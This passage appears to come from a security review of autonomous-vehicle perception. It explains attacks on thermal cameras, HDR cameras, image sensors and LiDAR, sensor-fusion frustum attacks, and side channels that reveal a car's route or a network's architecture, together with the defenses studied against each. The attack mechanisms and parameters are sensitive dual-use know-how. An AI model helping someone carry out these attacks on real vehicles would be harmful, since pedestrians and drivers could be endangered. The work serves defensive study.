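The 85 per cent success rate means that the network was wrong in 85 per cent of the frames in the recorded videos, not that a car would miss the sign 85 times in 100. A driving system doesn't decide frame by frame, so a fairly small difference in success rate can determine whether it detects the sign. Suppose that a tracker accepts a stop sign after three detections in a row, that the approach lasts 60 frames, and that the errors are independent of one another. A sticker that hides the sign in 63.5 per cent of frames, the outdoor rate from 2018, would still leave an 87 per cent chance that the tracker accepts the sign. At a rate of 85 per cent, that chance drops to about 15 per cent.

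However, errors in successive frames are not independent, because each picture closely resembles the last. Failures tend to come in runs, so their position matters more than their number. A detector that misses the sign from far away but detects it at 40 metres may leave time for a normal stop. If a detector with the same share of failed frames instead lost the sign for the last 40 metres, whether the car stopped would depend on how long the software keeps the sign in memory. This correlation also means that 230 frames from a few videos carry much less information than 230 separate approaches would.

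Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. The 2018 detector experiments counted any frame without a detected stop sign, including any in which the detector would have missed an ordinary sign too. Such misses are most likely with small, distant signs, on which detectors do worse, as the 2017 reply to Eykholt and colleagues noted. Lyu and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only cars that the detector had found in normal paint, so the two studies' percentages can't be compared directly.

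## Experiments that disturb cameras, thermal imagers and LiDAR

A sticker misleads the neural network even though the camera records the scene correctly, whereas a sensor signal attack falsifies the recording itself. The network may then interpret the recording correctly but still be wrong about the scene. Retraining the network can't make it detect a pedestrian the sensor never recorded, so most defenses against these attacks work inside the sensor or compare its data with another sensor's.

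### Thermal cameras

Zoox and Nuro, two developers of driverless vehicles, have fitted thermal cameras to help find people in darkness and fog. The raw readings of such a camera can have up to 65,536 levels, which its software compresses into 256 shades. A common method, plateau equalisation, limits how many shades the most common temperatures can take up and so leaves more for rarer ones, such as a pedestrian's. If no temperature is common enough to reach the limit, the method amounts to linear scaling:

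shade = α · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min) · 255

Here I is a pixel's raw reading, I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest readings in the image, and α is a constant of the camera. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) showed in *The Heat is On* that one hot object can raise I_max and darken everything else. Suppose the lowest reading is 6,000, a pedestrian reads 7,200 and the hottest object reads 7,500. With α at 0.83, the value they fitted to one camera, the pedestrian's shade is 169. If an attacker adds a source that reads 16,000, the shade drops to 25. The source can be anywhere in the image because I_max applies to every pixel. In their measurements, the pedestrian's shade fell by 91 per cent with a source 2 metres from the camera and by 50 per cent with one at 20 metres.

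In an outdoor test, a heat source stood 5 metres from three cameras while a pedestrian crossed at distances of 5 to 12 metres. At night without the source, three detectors found the pedestrian in at least 96 per cent of images. With the source, the detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from two of the cameras, by day and by night. The third camera, which uses a proprietary form of equalisation, did somewhat better. One detector still found the pedestrian in 26 to 46 per cent of that camera's night images, depending on the distance.

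These results depend on the scene triggering linear scaling. At one typical limit, 19 per cent of the images in a road data set from the camera maker FLIR would trigger it without an attacker, as would 61 per cent of those in another thermal data set. For the night test, the researchers set the FLIR camera's limit so that linear scaling would occur. The camera's 100 per cent miss rate therefore applies to scenes that trigger linear scaling, and these may be a minority on real roads.

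A second attack uses calibration. Thermal sensors drift, so the software keeps estimating a correction for each pixel and applies a new one every few minutes. The estimate is a weighted moving average of recent readings:

estimate now = ω · new reading + (1 − ω) · previous estimate

where ω is the weight of the newest reading. If a hot object stays in view, the estimate rises at those pixels. After the object has gone, the camera continues to subtract the inflated correction, which leaves a dark shape until the next calibration. A source with a human outline leaves a human outline, and the detectors report a pedestrian. The exposure took between a few seconds and about a minute and a half, with the source half a metre from two of the cameras and 3 metres from the third. The car would therefore have to stand near the source for a while, for instance at a traffic light.

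The researchers repeated both attacks with the cameras on a car travelling at 40 kilometres an hour. In one test, the car started 50 metres from a pedestrian beside the heat source and drove towards them. In the other, it drove 500 metres with the false shape already in the image. Each image counts as a trial.

| Camera | Images with a missed pedestrian (range over three detectors) | Images with a false pedestrian (lowest of three detectors) |
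|---|---|---|
| FLIR Boson | 100% | 55.1% |
| InfiRay T2S | 93–100% | 91.8% |
| XK-C130 | 43–78% | 83.6% |

The 91 per cent success rate in the paper's abstract is for the most susceptible camera. For a complete driving system, a missed pedestrian is more serious than a false one. The approach from 50 metres takes 4.5 seconds, and a tracker can't start a track without detections. The false pedestrian stays at the same place in the image while the car moves, so a tracker would have to treat it as a person travelling ahead of the car at 40 kilometres an hour. Software that checks whether speeds are plausible might reject it, but the experiments didn't include any stage after the detector.

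The third attack relies on reflections inside the lens. A bright source produces a faint copy, or ghost, on the opposite side of the image centre. In ordinary cameras, ghosts take the polygonal shape of the aperture, but thermal cameras usually have round apertures, and their ghosts keep the shape of the source. When the FLIR camera stood 2 metres from a human-shaped source, all three detectors reported a pedestrian in every image. When the camera moved towards the source at 2.5 kilometres an hour, one detector reported a pedestrian in 76 per cent of images, and the others did so in 28 and 24 per cent.

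Bhupathiraju and colleagues also added the equalisation effect digitally to FLIR's road images. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.35, 0.30 and 0.73 to below 0.1 for all three detectors. The first two detectors were already weak without the attack. The abstract gives a drop of 50 per cent, but these scores imply relative falls of at least two thirds.

Other attacks change how a person looks to the camera rather than how the camera processes the image. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, a survey by Aaryan and Zhou (2026), describes a board of small light bulbs that lowered a detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5 per cent in recorded video. Other researchers used hot and cold patches on clothing. These methods require less knowledge of the camera than the equalisation and calibration attacks, but the attacker has to control what the person wears or carries.

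Each of the three defenses in *The Heat is On* changes the processing step under attack. The first removes sudden spikes from the distribution of temperatures before scaling the image. In tests with a stationary pedestrian next to a heat source, it restored detection to 96.3 per cent at 20 metres and 100 per cent at 10 metres or less. The second stops updating a pixel's correction if it has risen for too long without a pause. A real pedestrian stayed visible while standing in view for five minutes, because small movements kept interrupting the rise.

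The third defense darkens the point opposite any very hot object, where a ghost would appear, and it suppressed every ghost in the test. Bhupathiraju and colleagues argue that it won't darken people because they aren't hot enough to trigger it, but it might still darken a pedestrian standing opposite a hot exhaust pipe.

### Pulsed light and high-dynamic-range cameras

An ordinary camera can't record both a dark street and bright headlights well in a single exposure. Many cameras therefore take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them into one high-dynamic-range image. Short exposures keep detail in the bright areas, and long ones keep it in the dark areas. Merging works only if the lighting stays about the same across the exposures.

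Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, used pulsed light to break that assumption. The unwanted light in an exposure is proportional to the source's brightness multiplied by the time the pulses overlap with the exposure. One commercial sensor takes exposures of about 0.8, 6.25 and 50 milliseconds. A flash may miss the shortest exposure entirely, while several fall within the longest. The merging software then receives contradictory records of the same scene and may produce an image darker than one taken without added light.

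To separate this effect from ordinary glare, the researchers compared pulsed light with steady light of the same measured brightness and with flashes at random frequencies. They tested seven cameras in a dim room from 2 metres. Under pulsed light, half of the frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7 per cent of those from a Wyze security camera were at least 80 per cent darker than under steady light. Several other cameras produced brighter images instead. When a camera was not merging exposures, 27.0 per cent of its frames were at least 50 per cent darker, but only 1.0 per cent were at least 80 per cent darker. Merging exposures therefore probably explains the most extreme failures but not all of the disturbance.

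The automotive test used a comma 3X, the device that runs openpilot. The car was stationary, with the light 3 metres in front of the camera. In 23 of 100 frames, the area around a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness, and in the worst frame the cone's contrast with the background fell by 90.8 per cent. The areas around a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter, with glare and lens flare nearby.

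openpilot's screen normally showed a green path on an empty road and a red one when an object blocked the way. Under the pulsed light it showed neither. Domeke and colleagues don't attribute this to any particular part of the software, and here they compared the attack only with an unlit source. Steady glare from the same position might have had the same effect.

Distance and daylight limit the attack. Received light falls with the square of the distance, so a source at 30 metres delivers a hundredth of what it delivers at 3 metres. In the researchers' simulations, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 metres, and in daytime it stayed below about 8 per cent even at the closest range. A car at 50 kilometres an hour covers 10 metres in 0.7 seconds, so a roadside light would be in range only briefly, though one on a vehicle ahead could stay in range for longer.

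As a defense, Domeke and colleagues propose discarding any exposure that disagrees with the others before merging. In 756 simulated night images, their prototype identified the corrupted exposure every time and reduced the median brightness error from 60.46 to 12.60 per cent. However, they corrupted only the longest of three exposures, and the prototype added 109 milliseconds per image. Some newer sensors capture bright and dark areas simultaneously, which removes most of the time gap that the attack needs.

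*Invisible Reflections* (2024) describes an attack that reflects infrared laser light off traffic signs. People can't see the light, but cameras without an infrared filter record it. A filter is the obvious remedy, though it somewhat reduces night vision. In *Blinded by the beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) used a fixed laser pattern that needs no continuous adjustment, and paired it with a real-time defense. An attacker who can touch the camera has simpler options, such as making a fine scratch on the lens that spreads the light of a lamp into a streak.

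### Radio interference and coloured strips

Radio waves can disturb a camera without a line of sight, because the cable between the image sensor and the processor acts as an antenna. In *Signal Injection Attacks against CCD Image Sensors*, Köhler, Baker and Martinovic (2021) used this effect to control the brightness of individual pixels in charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which are now found mainly in scientific and industrial cameras. *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2025) contrasts this precise control with the coarser effects on CMOS sensors, which most current cameras use.

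Each pixel of a CMOS colour sensor measures only red, green or blue. Rows of red and green pixels alternate with rows of green and blue ones, and software fills in the missing colours from neighbouring pixels. If interference destroys a row on its way to the processor, the software assigns the wrong colours to the rows after it, and a coloured strip appears across the image.

Liao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?*, measured how such strips affect driving software. Real attack images are expensive to collect, so they wrote a program to simulate the colour error and compared it with real interference on 100 photographs at three levels of severity. Across a dozen detectors, they found no statistically significant difference in accuracy loss between simulated and real interference. This is reassuring, but it does not show that the two are equivalent.

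They then applied the simulation to 10,000 road images and tested three networks that detect vehicles and mark the drivable area. The table shows the average fall in the vehicle-detection score relative to images without strips.

| Scene | 1–6 strips | 7–12 strips | 13–20 strips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 21.7% | 52.7% | 70.9% |
| City street | 10.3% | 35.8% | 59.3% |
| Residential street | 11.8% | 37.8% | 60.9% |

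Liao and colleagues suggest that cluttered city scenes make the networks rely on finer detail and so depend less on any one part of the image. The drivable-area score fell much less, by 11 to 14 per cent at the highest severity. But a small average loss can still include a dangerous error. In one example, the network marked the oncoming lane as drivable.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, propose a defense that needs no new hardware. Many sensors have some pixels under a permanent cover, which the camera uses to measure its own electronic noise. Light from the scene can't change them, but radio interference can. The software raises an alarm if a covered pixel exceeds a threshold θ. If the attack adds δ to that pixel, and N(x) is the probability that ordinary noise stays at or below x, the chance of altering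 r rows unnoticed is

N(θ − δ)^r

An attacker with a 90 per cent chance of escaping notice in one row would have about a 0.5 per cent chance over 50 rows. The formula assumes that noise in different rows is independent. If noise alone exceeded the threshold in one row out of 1,000, an image with 1,000 rows would, by the same formula, have a 63 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The threshold must therefore be high, or the software must combine evidence from many rows.

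In the best case, Zhang and colleagues could set the detector so that it missed 2.7 per cent of attacks and raised false alarms at the same rate. They placed their antenna 5 to 20 centimetres from a small computer with an exposed camera cable. Tests at these distances provide little evidence about attacks from the roadside, although earlier researchers showed that a device the size of a credit card could work close to a car's camera.

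### False and missing echoes in LiDAR

A LiDAR can't tell by the light alone whether an echo comes from its own pulse. To create a false point at a chosen distance, an attacker must time a pulse precisely, because an error of 6.7 billionths of a second moves the point by a metre. Early LiDARs fired at regular intervals, so an attacker could predict when the next pulse would come. *ATLAS* (2026), a collection of simulated attacks for testing LiDAR software, cites earlier work in which attackers injected thousands of points per frame, enough to form the shape of an object. The attacker needs to know the sensor's published scan pattern but nothing about the neural network.

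Manufacturers have since introduced two features, originally to stop LiDARs from interfering with each other. Some LiDARs randomly vary the time between pulses. If the attacker's guess at the timing is off by a millionth of a second, the false point appears 150 metres from its intended place, so the points meant to form a phantom object end up scattered. Other LiDARs give each pulse a recognisable pattern, known as a fingerprint, and reject echoes without it.

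Both features make it harder to inject a phantom, but they protect less against attacks that make objects disappear. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of LiDAR attacks, describes one that needs no synchronisation. It floods the receiver with rapid pulses, so the real echo is lost among the false ones. According to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026), the result is close to random noise, and the point positions no longer contain enough information to recover the scene. That paper proposes using the full waveform instead, which is the record of received light over time from which the LiDAR normally extracts a few points.

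A cloud of random points is easy to notice, so software could recognise that the sensor has failed and slow the car down. The attack would then cause an unnecessary stop rather than hide a pedestrian. The failure would be harder to detect if the attacker disturbed only a narrow range of directions around the pedestrian.

*A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) notes that adapted flooding attacks still work against LiDARs with timing fingerprints. It presents a chip that chooses new random parameters for every pulse. The design assumes that the attacker may know how the defense works but can't predict the next parameters, which is a stricter threat model than one that relies on keeping the design secret.

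A random code cannot stop an attack that returns the LiDAR's own light. *Seeing is Deceiving* (Yahia, Alla and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary mirrors for such an attack. A mirror deflects the LiDAR's pulse towards another object. If the echo returns by the same route, the LiDAR places that object straight behind the mirror, at the combined distance from the LiDAR to the mirror and from the mirror to the object. The mirror can create a false object and conceal its own surface at the same time. *MirrorGuard* (2026) is a defense against this kind of attack.

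Radio interference can also bypass pulse coding. Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found in *PhantomLiDAR* that it could affect the receiving circuit, the monitoring sensors and the beam-steering parts, even in LiDARs that had passed strict electromagnetic compatibility tests. Those tests cover accidental interference, but an attacker can search for the signal that a circuit responds to most strongly.

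### LiDAR trials on moving vehicles

Much of the LiDAR evidence comes from tests with stationary equipment, and the sensor of a moving car is harder to hit. From 50 metres away, a sensor window 10 centimetres high spans only about a tenth of a degree, and the attacker has to keep the beam on it as the car moves and bounces. *WIP* (2024), a preliminary study of attacks at cruising speed, identifies this aiming problem as a major obstacle for a roadside attacker. In an earlier experiment described in *Navigating Threats*, the attacker was in a second moving vehicle.

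Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built equipment that detects a vehicle's LiDAR, tracks it and aims at it automatically. They designed it for high speeds and long distances, but when they tried to hide objects from a vehicle running Autoware, an open-source driving system, they kept to 5 kilometres an hour to avoid damaging the site. They ran these tests at night on a closed private road, with a licensed driver in the vehicle. A success in these tests shows that the attack can affect working driving software in a moving vehicle. At that speed, though, the car covers only 1.4 metres a second, so aiming at the LiDAR and braking in time are both fairly easy.

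LiDAR attacks can also cause errors in a car's estimate of its own position. Many automated vehicles compare the current scan with a stored map, and false points can make the wrong position the best match. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports errors of more than 4.2 metres, which is more than the width of a typical lane, for three common localisation methods in trials on real ground vehicles. The attack was less reliable in places with many distinctive features, such as city streets.

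In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) improved the attack for such places by coordinating how the false points move from scan to scan. They also proposed a defense that uses the car's inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation. If the scans imply a sudden sideways jump that those sensors did not detect, the software can reject the new position. Inertial estimates drift over time, so this check should work better against sudden jumps than slow shifts.

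### When two sensors agree on a false answer

Several of these papers suggest sensor fusion as protection, and some evidence supports this. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) found that attacks on cameras alone had limited effect on vehicles with several types of sensor. It also tested five attacks on LiDAR, using simulators and recorded driving data, and found LiDAR to be a more critical weakness. So how much fusion helps depends on which sensor the attacker corrupts and how much weight the software gives that sensor.

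Networks that combine thermal and ordinary camera images can fail when they rely too heavily on the thermal ones. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two such networks, altering only the thermal images. Before the attack, both scored at least 0.94 in average precision for pedestrians. Linear scaling lowered the score by 0.80 for the network that merges the images pixel by pixel, and by 0.31 for the one that first extracts features from each. The abstract's figure of 45 per cent matches neither result. Ghosts produced false pedestrians in up to 98.0 and 91.1 per cent of images, respectively. The ordinary images contained the correct information throughout, but the networks had learned to rely on heat to find people.

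All of these fusion results come from synthesised images, unlike the road tests with thermal cameras alone. Aaryan and Zhou point out that the risk is greatest at night. If the software relies on the thermal camera because the ordinary one captures little, a false heat pattern can determine the fused result.

An attacker can also choose false data that the second sensor does not contradict. Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Cyber Attacks Can Fool LiDAR on Autonomous Vehicles* describes a method that places false LiDAR points within the camera's view of a real object. Researchers call it a frustum attack, after the cone-like volume behind each box in a camera image. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so an object anywhere in that volume can fit the same box.

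Simple geometry shows how much freedom this gives. An object's width and height in the image both shrink in proportion to its distance. If a real car at distance z₁ and a false one of the same size at a greater distance z₂ lie on the same line of sight, their boxes have an intersection over union of

(z₁ / z₂)²

For a real car at 20 metres and a matching threshold of 0.5, the software would accept a false LiDAR box between about 14 and 28 metres. The real car would usually still return echoes, so the software would also have to choose between two LiDAR boxes for one camera box. Checking the distances against radar or a stereo camera could expose the false box. Gupta and Passerone report that researchers tested the frustum attack on three LiDAR-only designs and five fusion models, which combined the sensors' data at different stages of processing.

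A more ambitious attacker would create the same phantom in both the camera and the LiDAR. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) studies such coordinated false signals. Khan and colleagues, in their review of 48 studies, propose a similar attack that combines an infrared laser aimed at the camera with false LiDAR echoes. They present it as proof of a practical threat, but they tested it only in a digital simulation. On a road, the attacker would have to keep a beam on each sensor of a moving car and make the phantoms match in position, size and timing. The simulation shows that fusion software can accept matching false signals, but it does not show how often an attacker could produce them.

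*What Would Trojans Do?* proposes two defenses for sensor fusion. One uses how often the sensors disagree to estimate the probability that one of them is under attack. The other tracks objects separately for each sensor and combines the tracks afterwards, so that false data from one sensor does not immediately contaminate the rest. Both need at least one uncompromised sensor that can observe the object in question. Radar can confirm that something solid is ahead, but neither radar nor LiDAR can reliably identify the colour of a traffic light when the camera cannot.

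## Measurements of what neighbouring software can learn

A program that shares a processor with a car's driving software, such as a music app, may try to find out where the car is going or which neural network it uses, whereas attacks on cameras and LiDAR aim to change what the car perceives. The operating system can stop the app from reading the driving software's data, but not from observing the load on the shared processor. Carmakers can save money by running entertainment and driving software on one chip. *Stealthy Tracking of Autonomous Vehicles with Cache Side Channels* (Luo, Myers and Suh, 2020) gives the example of Visteon's SmartCore, a commercial product that runs entertainment and driver assistance on the same processor.

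### Caches and thermal readings

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When it is full, new data push out old data. In a prime-and-probe attack, a program fills the cache with its own data, waits for other software to run, and then times how long each piece takes to read back. A slow read means the other software has pushed that piece out. The attacker learns which parts of the cache the other software used, but not what it stored there.

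Heat and power use also depend on the work a chip is doing. The power its circuits draw as they switch is roughly

P ≈ α · C · V² · f

where α is the share of the circuits that switch in each clock cycle, C their electrical capacitance, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. More demanding work raises α, which raises the power use and then the temperature. When the chip gets too hot, thermal management lowers the voltage and the frequency to protect it.

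On ordinary Linux systems, any program can usually read the graphics processor's (GPU's) temperature and frequency, and often its power use. Aaryan and Zhou explain in their survey that these readings typically stay open because they are used for diagnostics and because the default permissions treat temperature as a shared service. A carmaker can't simply remove the readings, because thermal management needs them to be accurate.

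If a program does the same work on every frame, neighbouring software can learn little more than which program is running, but if the workload depends on the road, it can also learn something about the journey.

### Inferring a route from cache timing

Luo and colleagues studied adaptive Monte Carlo localisation, a method that finds a vehicle's position by comparing LiDAR scans with a stored map. The software keeps a set of guesses about the position, called particles, and gives more weight to those that fit the latest scan. If the guesses lie close together, a few are enough. If they are spread out, the software needs more, and it calculates the number as

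N = (k − 1)/(2ε) · [ 1 − 2/(9(k − 1)) + z · √(2/(9(k − 1))) ]³

Here k is the number of map cells that contain at least one particle, ε is the allowed error, and z is a constant set by the required confidence that the error stays within ε. With ε = 0.05 and z = 2.33, the software needs about 500 particles when they are spread over 30 cells and about 3,600 when they are spread over 300.

In the tests, the software used between 500 and 16,000 particles to estimate the vehicle's position, and the number was nearly always at one of those limits. It tended to jump when the vehicle turned, because turning made the position less certain. More particles take up more memory, so the turns left a trace in the cache.

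The attack program, which had no special privileges or access to the sensors, recorded cache timings several times a second. One classifier used these timings to classify the number of particles at each moment as high or low. A second classifier compared the resulting sequence with sequences from known routes.

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on a simulated robot that drove seven routes through a maze, 20 times each. They also used recordings from a Nissan LEAF that had driven a 10-kilometre route around central Oxford in 2014 and 2015. They divided this route into seven segments and replayed 126 recordings on a computer similar to one used in Apollo, Baidu's automated-driving platform. They then tested whether the attack program could identify the segment in each recording.

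| Task | Cache of a single core | Cache shared by all cores | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route in the simulated maze | 81.4% | 75.0% | 14.3% |
| Segment of the Oxford route | 74.6% | 73.0% | 14.3% |
| Final position in the maze, within 3 cells on a 16-by-16 grid | 74.6% | 70.1% | 20.2% |

The single-core attack is idealised because the researchers placed both programs on the same core and chose their priorities. The attack through the shared cache is more realistic and did almost as well. The 73.0 per cent figure comes from 126 recordings, so its margin of error is about 8 percentage points.

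The second classifier was 79.4 per cent accurate on Oxford when the researchers gave it the true particle numbers. Measuring them through the cache therefore lowered accuracy by only about 5 or 6 percentage points, and most of the errors arose because the segments' sequences were hard to tell apart. The researchers had padded the shorter sequences to a common length, so the classifier's input also indicated how long each segment took, and some of the accuracy may come from duration rather than from turns.

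The attacker has to know the possible routes in advance and collect training data on them, for instance with another vehicle. Choosing among seven segments is much easier than choosing among all the routes in a city. Luo and colleagues expect poor results on long highways, where the number of particles rarely changes, and on street grids, because the method can't distinguish left turns from right turns. Some other localisation methods, such as a Kalman filter, do nearly the same work whatever the sensors record, so they would leak little. The researchers suggest that object detectors with a variable workload could leak information about the scene, but they did not test one.

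### Identifying workloads from temperature, frequency and power

Cache attacks require careful timing, whereas a program can get temperature and frequency readings by asking the operating system. *DF-SCA* (2022) describes how a program can identify the websites a user visits from frequency readings alone, on Intel, AMD and Arm processors. Aaryan and Zhou tested whether such readings could also be used to identify the kinds of computation used in perception.

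A workstation with an Intel Xeon processor and a recent NVIDIA GPU ran eight workloads one at a time. Four used the main processor: idling, matrix multiplication, a Fourier transform and cryptographic hashing. The other four were standard image-recognition networks on the GPU. A program without special privileges recorded seven readings ten times a second, including temperatures, clock frequencies and GPU power. Each workload ran 12 times in each of two sessions, giving 192 windows of 25 seconds.

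For each window, a classifier received the average, spread, minimum, maximum and trend of every reading. The researchers scored it by macro-F1. The F1 score of one workload is

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

where precision is the share of windows given that label that really belong to the workload, and recall is the share of the workload's windows that the classifier found. Macro-F1 is the average over all workloads. The classifier scored 0.958, compared with 0.125 for guessing. A classifier trained on one session and tested on the other still scored 0.941, so the result doesn't depend on the conditions of a single session.

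The readings overlap in what they reveal. Frequency alone gave a score of 0.787, temperature 0.726 and GPU power 0.709, so an attacker who loses one reading to a defense can fall back on the others. Aaryan and Zhou simulated several defenses by altering the attacker's recorded data.

| Change to the attacker's data | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.958 |
| Random noise on temperature, standard deviation 5 °C | 0.953 |
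| GPU power removed | 0.842 |
| GPU power removed, temperature rounded to 2 °C, one reading per second | 0.822 |

Noise in the temperature readings barely affected the attacker, but the error of a program that predicts the chip's temperature rose from 2.93 to 10.02 °C. Thermal management that relied on these readings might slow the chip down too early or too late.

Other programs running on the computer were a greater obstacle. In a separate test with only the four GPU networks, the score was again 0.958 when each ran alone. It dropped to 0.829 with another program on the main processor and to 0.582 with another program on the GPU. Guessing would score about 0.25. The test was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the last score runs from 0.34 to 0.76. A car's computer usually runs several tasks at once, so the scores under load probably better reflect what an attacker could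 achieve in a car.

Aaryan and Zhou present their experiment as evidence that the mechanism works, not as an estimate of the risk in a car. They did not test any automotive chips or driving software.

### Recovering a network's architecture

A network's architecture is its list of layers, with the type and size of each. Knowing it helps an attacker build a closer surrogate, but a white-box attack also requires the weights. *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) showed that a co-tenant could reconstruct an architecture by using the cache to observe which shared-library functions the network called.

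Later cache attacks also recovered the sizes of the layers. Most layers multiply matrices, and an attacker can work out the dimensions from the number of times the software repeats certain steps. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, gives an example in which the attacker finds a 64-by-576 filter matrix in a layer whose input has 64 channels. Since √(576/64) = 3, the layer must use filters of 3 by 3 pixels. Cache Telepathy, one such attack, reduced the number of possible architectures from 5.4 trillion to 16 for the network VGG-16, and from 6 × 10⁴⁶ to 512 for the deeper ResNet-50.

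Gao, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *DeepTheft*, used power readings instead. They trained a recognition program on 50,000 recordings of 10,000 architectures running on an Intel Xeon processor, then tested it on 1,152 architectures that were not in the training data. It scored 99.75 per cent, on a measure where one wrong entry in a list of 20 layers would give 95 per cent. Ordinary programs can no longer read Intel's power counter on a standard Linux system, but the researchers found that programs in Docker, a common tool for isolating software, still could. When they used CPU frequency, which any program on their server could read, the score was 99.04 per cent.

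These scores depend on the processor and the background load. The score fell to 59.83 per cent on a different Intel processor, but training on another 100 architectures on that processor raised it to 97.55 per cent. An attacker would therefore need a computer of the same type, which is easy to get if the target is a production car. Heavy background load cut the score to 46.71 per cent.

The short recording time is a bigger obstacle to using this method in a car. Gao and colleagues' networks processed 64 to 256 images at a time, so a single layer took about a second on average and produced about 1,000 power readings. A driving network that processes 20 frames a second has at most 50 milliseconds per frame. At the same sampling rate, that gives at most 50 readings for the whole network, which may have more than 100 layers. An attacker could combine recordings from many frames, but it is unclear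 how much detail this would recover.

In *DNN Model Architecture Fingerprinting Attack on CPU-GPU Edge Devices*, Patwari, Hafiz and colleagues (2022) tried to identify only the family a network belongs to, such as ResNet or VGG. This is an easier task, but they tested it on hardware closer to a car's, three models of NVIDIA's Jetson. Their program needed no special privileges to read the computer's total memory use and its processor and GPU load. On the smallest Jetson, it identified the correct family out of eight in 99 per cent of cases, and in 87.2 per cent for versions of the networks that were not in its training data.

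Memory use alone was almost as informative as all the readings together. The recorded program loaded a network, classified one image and stopped, so much of the pattern probably came from loading. A car loads its networks when it starts and then runs them continuously, so an attack program would have to be active at start-up. Other software could also hide the pattern. Accuracy was 86.4 per cent while a second program repeatedly encrypted 10 megabytes of data, but 16.9 per cent with 100 megabytes, close to the 12.5 per cent expected from guessing.

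Patwari and colleagues also measured how much knowing the target network's family helps an attacker make adversarial examples. Their target, a DenseNet, classified about 83 per cent of small test photographs correctly. Adversarial examples made on other families reduced this to between 51 and 61 per cent, and those made on DenseNets to 28 per cent. However, a third of the DenseNet examples came from the same architecture as the target, so the result overstates the value of knowing only the family. The gain may also depend on the attack, since an exact match between surrogate and target helped the printed edge patches but not the camouflaged car.

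Recovering the weights is harder. Researchers have done it on Jetson computers, but with an electromagnetic probe at the chip rather than with software.

### How much carries over to cars

None of these experiments ran attack software on a car's own computer. The Oxford test comes closest, because it used LiDAR and motion data from a real car in traffic. It shows that real driving changes the workload of this localisation method enough to identify a stretch of road. However, the cache measurements came from a desktop-class processor, and the attack applies only to cars that use a method with a similarly variable workload.

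The telemetry and architecture results are less directly related to cars. They show that several kinds of processor leak information, including the Arm processors in the Jetsons. Aaryan and Zhou cite earlier work in which phone and laptop chips from Apple, Samsung and Qualcomm let ordinary programs read temperature, power and frequency, and they note that related Qualcomm chips appear in cars. But each carmaker decides which readings an app can access, and there are no public recordings from automotive chips. A carmaker could therefore learn a good deal by checking which readings its entertainment system can access, and how often.

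Other tasks running in a car add noise, and in the tests, heavy background load hindered the attack more than any of the simulated restrictions on readings. But many people drive the same route every day, so an app could record the same journey dozens of times and average out some of the noise. In Gao and colleagues' test with a web server in the background, combining three recordings of each network raised the score from 94.77 to 96.91 per cent.

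### Defenses and their cost

Restricting the readings takes little computing time. Aaryan and Zhou recommend giving thermal management full precision while other software gets only coarse or delayed values. This preserves thermal safety, but no implementation is openly available, and nobody has measured how well it works in a car. The restriction also has to cover every informative reading.

Even when the readings are restricted or filtered, a program can estimate the clock frequency by timing its own calculations. If the frequency drops from 2.0 to 1.8 gigahertz, a fixed calculation takes 11 per cent longer. *Frequency Throttling Side-Channel Attack* (2022) therefore concludes that these measures can't stop leaks through the frequency itself. This leak may be weak, since timing alone gave a score of only 0.297 in Aaryan and Zhou's eight-workload test.

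Fixing the clock frequency would close that leak, but the chip would have to run at a slower rate that it can sustain on the hottest day. If that rate is 1.4 gigahertz instead of 2.0, a calculation that took 35 milliseconds would take 50. Turning off thermal management and keeping the higher rate would risk damaging the chip. A less drastic option is to give perception its own clock domain, a part of the chip whose frequency changes independently of the rest. Neighbouring software would then no longer slow down with perception's clock, but heat would still spread through the chip, and the separate domain could reduce performance or the margin against overheating. Aaryan and Zhou list these drawbacks as unmeasured.

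Partitioning the cache gives each program its own section, so programs cannot push out each other's data. Perception then has less cache and may run more slowly. Luo and colleagues list several partitioning designs, and others that randomise where data go in the cache, but give no figures for how much they slow perception. Many of the designs need new hardware.

Partitioning also protects only the resource it divides. *PAGE404* (2026) describes a program that spied on workloads in a different hardware partition of the same NVIDIA GPU. One of its methods distinguished ten workloads with 94 per cent accuracy if they used a particular kind of memory allocation. The leak came from a feature that automatically moves data between memories, and a car's chip may not have this feature. *Inferring Sensitive Events in Multi-Mode Cyber-Physical Systems via Scheduling Side Channels* (2026) concerns leaks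 from the times at which the operating system runs each task, which a cache partition would not hide.

According to *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023), the existing mathematical proofs of isolation for seL4, an operating-system kernel designed for high security, ruled out leaks through stored data but did not cover timing.

The driving software could also do the same amount of work all the time. If the localisation software always used 16,000 particles, their number would no longer reveal the turns. On straight roads it would process 32 times as many particles as it needs. The computer must already be able to handle 16,000 to keep up in turns, so the main drawbacks would be higher energy use, more heat and less processor time for other tasks.

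Luo and colleagues recommend running the driving software on a separate computer until processors can guarantee timing isolation. A second computer adds cost, but it removes the shared cache and clock and prevents entertainment software from slowing perception.

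## Measurements of how much of the model can be copied from its emissions

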